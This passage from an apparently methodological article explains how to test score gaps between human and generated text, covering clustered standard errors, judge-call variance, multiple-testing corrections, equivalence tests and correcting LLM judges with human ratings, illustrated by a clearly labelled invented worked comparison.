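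Cutting off only one group's texts in mid-sentence can also lower the score, because MAUVE takes its embeddings from the last token of each text. In 2023, Tianxing He and colleagues tested MAUVE and other model-based metrics by inserting errors into texts and checking whether the scores fell. MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings was insensitive to errors at the beginning or in the middle of texts. Another embedding model may respond to different features, so MAUVE scores are comparable only when the model, the number of clusters and the maximum text length are the same.

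MAUVE also compares only the totals in each cluster. If a rewriting model turned half the sports articles into recipes and as many recipes into sports articles, the totals would stay the same. Yu and Xiong avoided this problem by checking whether each reworded text stayed in the same cluster as its original. After reward training, 99.2% of 500 texts did, compared with 42.2% for the untrained generator. But they used only eight clusters, which probably separate broad subjects better than styles. The reworded texts were still somewhat more predictable than the originals and scored almost a point higher on DataMan.

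## Testing the difference, with a worked comparison

Part of any gap between two groups of scores depends on which texts happened to be in the sample. We can use statistics to estimate how large that part might be, but not to determine whether the rest comes from authorship, because a formatting artefact that adds half a point to every generated text produces the same gap as a real half-point advantage. Many evaluators don't even estimate the effect of sampling. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

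### One difference per prompt

When a person and a model have answered the same prompt, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other and analyse the differences. If n pairs have differences with a standard deviation of s, then

standard error = s / √n

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the average difference to 1.96 above it.

Pairing removes the variation that the prompt adds to both scores. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 in both groups and the two ratings in a pair correlate at 0.37. With 300 pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.104, compared with 0.131 if the texts were treated as unrelated.

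Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions. If the two sets of scores vary equally, pairing reduces the variance of the estimate by a share equal to their correlation. (Miller's example gives a reduction of a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives a half. The same slip raises the sample size in a later example from about 730 questions to 969.)

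*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) applies the method to human and generated text. When several models answered a prompt, it averages their results and then subtracts the human result, so each prompt contributes one difference. Without averaging, 100 prompts and ten models would look like 1,000 independent comparisons, even though those comparisons reuse the same 100 prompts and human answers.

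### Texts that share a topic or a writer

The standard error above assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs on the same topic often aren't, since a model that knows a lot about volcanoes will do well on every question about them. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this. It is the share of the variance in the differences that lies between clusters, such as topics, instead of within them. For clusters of m pairs each,

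clustered standard error ≈ ordinary standard error × √(1 + (m − 1) · ICC)

Miller found that the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Answers by the same writer also form a cluster. If ten people wrote 30 answers each and the ICC is 0.2, the standard error is 2.6 times the ordinary one, and the 300 pairs contain about as much information as 44 independent pairs. Recruiting more writers would help much more than asking the same ten for more answers.

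An evaluator also has to decide which texts the claim covers. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval because the questions are only a sample of that population. If one model generated all the machine text, the sample contains no information about how much models differ. The evaluator then can't calculate an interval that covers other models, so the claim has to be about that model.

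### Bootstrap and permutation tests

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For clustered pairs, the program draws topics at random with replacement until it has as many as the original sample, keeps every pair in each drawn topic, and averages the differences. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters in this way.

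The bootstrap can be unreliable with small samples. In one of Arawjo's examples, with 20 items, the usual bootstrap interval contained the true difference only 88% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and he advises against most bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. With a few dozen topics, a t-interval computed from the topic averages is a reasonable alternative.

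A sign-flip permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If origin had no effect on the scores, each paired difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The program randomly flips the signs many times, flipping all the pairs in a topic together. The p-value is the share of these trials in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

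The number of clusters limits what the test can detect. Four topics have only 16 possible sign patterns, and at least two of them (the observed pattern and the one with every sign flipped) are as extreme as the result, so the p-value can't be below 0.125. With six topics the minimum is 0.031.

### Repeated judge calls

A judge may give the same text a 6 on one call and a 7 on the next. Suppose there are n prompts, with K human and K generated texts for each, and the judge rates every text R times. The variance of the average difference is then

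variance = σ²_prompt / n + σ²_text / (nK) + σ²_call / (nKR)

where the three σ² terms are the variation between prompts, between texts written for the same prompt, and between calls on the same text. More calls shrink only the last term, more texts per prompt shrink the last two, and more prompts shrink all three.

Suppose 300 paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.8, and a fifth of their variance comes from inconsistent judging. Averaging five judge scores per text reduces the standard error from 0.104 to 0.095. Treating the results as 1,500 independent differences would wrongly give 0.046.

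Repeated calls to the judge matter a lot for rating one essay and much less for comparing two large groups, because noise between calls mostly cancels out in an average over many items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in single ratings to inconsistency between calls on the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes less than 0.5% to it for an average over many items in a safety evaluation.

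Generating new texts is often more useful than judging the same texts again. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that fresh answers to the same prompt added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as repeated judging of the same answer. Averaging over several answers can make a comparison much more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

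Repeated calls are useless if the service returns a stored reply. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that 99.8% of the repeated ratings were initially exact copies from a cache, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Checking that each reply has its own identifier catches this.

#### Preferences that don't average out

If a judge consistently favours generated text, more prompts will only measure that preference more precisely. Anand studied the same problem with AI systems, using about 350,000 ratings. The variance of a system's average score includes the term

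σ²_(system × judge) / number of judges

for the extra credit that particular judges give particular systems. The number of items doesn't appear in it. Even with unlimited items, a single judge couldn't resolve differences smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points on a 0–5 scale, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in the published papers that Anand checked was 0.28 points.

Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one, so these limits are probably too pessimistic for a panel of good judges. The term nearly disappeared when judges chose between pairs of answers, but systems then won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second.

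Messing shows that when evaluators leave such variation out of their intervals, adding more items narrows the intervals around a value that depends on the chosen judge and prompt, so they contain the true value less and less often. In two of Messing's applications, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. They would be adequate for a claim about one judge's ratings, but not for a claim about quality in general.

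Adding judges reduces the effect of only those preferences that differ between them. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same documents, and differences between the documents explained only 34.4% of the variation in scores. Some of the rest came from some judges being stricter overall than others. That effect cancels out of the comparison when each judge rates both human and generated texts.

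### Trying many scorers

An evaluator who tests ten independent scorers at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant gap when none exists. Holm's correction reduces this risk by checking the p-values in order, from smallest to largest. With five tests, the smallest must be at most 0.05/5, the next at most 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. It accepts every result up to the largest p-value that meets its own threshold.

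| Scorer | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

In this invented example, A and B pass Holm's correction, and A through D pass the other correction. Both corrections must cover every comparison the evaluator ran, including any left out of the write-up.

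Different prompts and judge models also count as attempts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, using several wordings of each prompt. Picking a suitable model and prompt could make 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect look significant. Even without deliberate picking, the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't have prevented all of these errors, because a labelling bias can easily produce a p-value below the corrected threshold.

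### Small effects and claims of no difference

Before collecting data, an evaluator can estimate the smallest difference the study would reliably detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, that is

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

A study with a standard error of 0.2 would often miss a true gap of 0.3, since its smallest detectable difference is 0.56.

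A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups are the same. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to support a claim of no meaningful difference. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the difference is above the lower limit of the margin, and the other whether it is below the upper limit. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gives an easier method at the 5% level, checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

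An equivalence test requires choosing the margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the narrowest margin that each of its results would have passed. One estimated effect was −0.088 standard deviations, and the data excluded effects of 0.174 or more in either direction. The paper rightly doesn't call this equivalence, since any result would pass some margin chosen afterwards.

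### Correcting a judge with human ratings

An evaluator can use readers' ratings of a random sample of pairs to correct the judge's gap:

corrected gap = judge's gap in the main sample + average of (human gap − judge's gap) in the rated sample

If the samples are separate, the variances add:

standard error = √( SE² of the judge's gap + s² / m )

where m is the number of rated pairs and s is the standard deviation of the human-minus-judge differences. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the version for yes-or-no ratings. Subtracting the judge's average error without the second variance term would make the result look much more certain than it is.

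The correction is still needed when the judge agrees well with human raters. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect", at 0.80 to 0.90 on several standard measures. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error but a small consistent bias produces narrow intervals centered on the wrong value.

Arawjo also gives a real example using 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. The average ratings from six judges differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and the judges' agreement with human raters was respectable (weighted kappa = 0.66). But when trained raters scored all the essays, the topics didn't differ significantly (p = 0.47). Correcting the judges' ratings with 30 human-rated essays per topic gave p = 0.31, mostly because the correction included uncertainty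 that the first test left out. People wrote all the essays, so a difference between human and machine authorship couldn't have caused the gap in the judges' ratings.

The correction assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how this assumption can fail. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. It overstates the share of good answers by 10 percentage points when half are good, but its errors cancel when three-quarters are good. A correction estimated on the second sample would be zero, leaving the 10-point error in the first. For yes-or-no ratings, Lee and colleagues avoid this problem with the formula that also corrects a detector's flagged share. Drawing the rated texts at random from the main collection avoids it too.

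A judge may add little to the human ratings. Arawjo estimates the number of human ratings that the combined data are worth as

m / ( 1 − ρ² · (1 − m/N) )

where N is the total number of texts and ρ is the correlation between judge and human ratings. With 30 human ratings, 300 texts and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is 47, so the judge is worth 17 extra ratings. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per group, and refining the judge's prompt only on other texts. Lee and colleagues found that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena would have given a more precise estimate than using the same human labels alone.

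### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this comparison are invented. An evaluator wants to know whether one model answers questions better than people do when the answers have the same layout and length. Each of 300 prompts has one human and one generated answer, and a judge rates the answers from 1 to 10 without being told their origin. The evaluator decides in advance that a difference of less than 0.3 points wouldn't matter.

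The judge rates the generated answers 0.80 points higher on average. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.8, so the standard error is 1.8/√300 = 0.104 and the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 1.00. The evaluator can claim that the judge scores these generated files higher than these human ones, but not yet that the writing in them is better.

Putting all the answers in the same plain layout reduces the gap to 0.55, and matching their lengths as well reduces it to 0.30. Layout and length therefore accounted for 0.50 points of the original gap, and the remaining 0.30 is well outside the original interval. Collecting 30,000 pairs at the start would have narrowed that interval to between 0.78 and 0.82 without removing either confounder. If the standard deviation is still 1.8, the new interval is 0.10 to 0.50. The evaluator can now claim that the judge scores the generated answers higher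 even when layout and length are the same.

But the prompts cover only 60 topics, with five pairs each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.2. This multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 4 × 0.2) = 1.34, raising it to 0.139, and the interval becomes 0.03 to 0.57. The judge's preference probably extends to other topics of this kind, though it could be tiny or more than half a point. The smallest difference this design would reliably detect is 0.39. If the true gap is 0.30, the chance of detecting it was only about 58%.

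As a negative control, the evaluator compares two human sources using the same procedure, and the judge's ratings differ by 0.25. This is nearly as large as the 0.30 gap between the human and machine text, so the evaluator can no longer attribute that gap to authorship. Subtracting 0.25 from 0.30 wouldn't fix this, because another pair of human sources might differ by more, by less or in the opposite direction.

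With a second judge, the gap is only 0.05. If its standard error is also 0.139, its interval is −0.22 to 0.32, which includes both zero and the first judge's estimate. The evaluator therefore can't claim that the preference extends beyond the first judge, but also hasn't shown that the judges disagree. Testing for disagreement would require comparing their ratings pair by pair. The first judge's p-value, about 0.031, is also above the 0.025 limit that Holm's correction sets for the smaller of two p-values.

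*Autorubric* (2026) reports the same thing in a real comparison of two research assistants on 65 questions. The difference was significant with one judge (0.073, p = 0.003) but not with the other (0.039, p = 0.219).

Finally, people rate 60 separate pairs, randomly drawn from the same collection, prepared in the same way and each on a different topic. They prefer the generated answers by 0.02 points, and the first judge prefers them by 0.35. The corrected gap is

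0.30 + (0.02 − 0.35) = −0.03

The human-minus-judge differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the correction has a standard error of 1.5/√60 = 0.194. The combined standard error is √(0.139² + 0.194²) = 0.239, and the interval is about −0.50 to 0.44.

The evaluator can now say that there is no clear evidence of a difference in quality, as these readers judge it, and that a difference of almost half a point in either direction remains possible. The evaluator cannot say that the answers are equally good, because the 90% interval, −0.42 to 0.36, extends beyond the margin of 0.3 on both sides. The evaluator also has not proved that the judge is biased, because the interval for the correction, −0.71 to 0.05, includes zero.

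The judge's scores also help very little. If the human differences have a standard deviation of 1.8 too, the 60 human-rated pairs alone give an interval of −0.44 to 0.48, slightly narrower than the corrected one. Prediction-powered methods can improve on this by giving the judge's scores less weight. The best weight here is about 0.48, which narrows the interval to about −0.38 to 0.37. If there is truly no difference, the evaluator would need people to rate about 310 pairs on separate topics to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.3 points.

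### What each check can reveal

| Check | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Paired interval or permutation test | Whether chance could explain the gap | A confounder that affects most pairs |
| Clustering by topic or writer | Overstated precision | The effect of a trait that all texts on one side share |
| Equalising layout and length | How much of the gap comes from them | Other differences between the sources |
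| Human text against human text | Gaps that arise without machine authorship | The effect of a trait that all the human texts share |
| Repeated judge calls | Inconsistent ratings | Consistent preferences |
| A second judge | Preferences specific to one judge | Preferences that both judges share |
| Correction for multiple tests | Results that may be lucky finds | A bias in the scorers, or tests nobody reported |
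| Human ratings of a random sample | The judge's average error relative to those readers | The readers' own biases |
| Equivalence test | Whether the data rule out differences beyond the margin | Whether smaller differences matter |

Readers can't apply these checks to a published comparison if its authors leave out the details. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. A report on a score comparison should disclose:

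- the claim, the texts it covers and the smallest difference that matters, with a note of anything decided after seeing the scores
- the sources, the brief, the rules for selecting texts, and the number of prompts, topics, writers and models
- every change to layout or length, with the gap before and after it
- the scorer's exact version, prompt and settings, and the number of calls per text
- the interval for the gap, and whether the calculation treated texts, prompts, topics or writers as independent
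- every scorer, prompt and analysis tried, including those that found no gap
- the results of the negative controls
- who rated the human sample, how the evaluator chose it, how well the raters agreed, and the gap before and after correction
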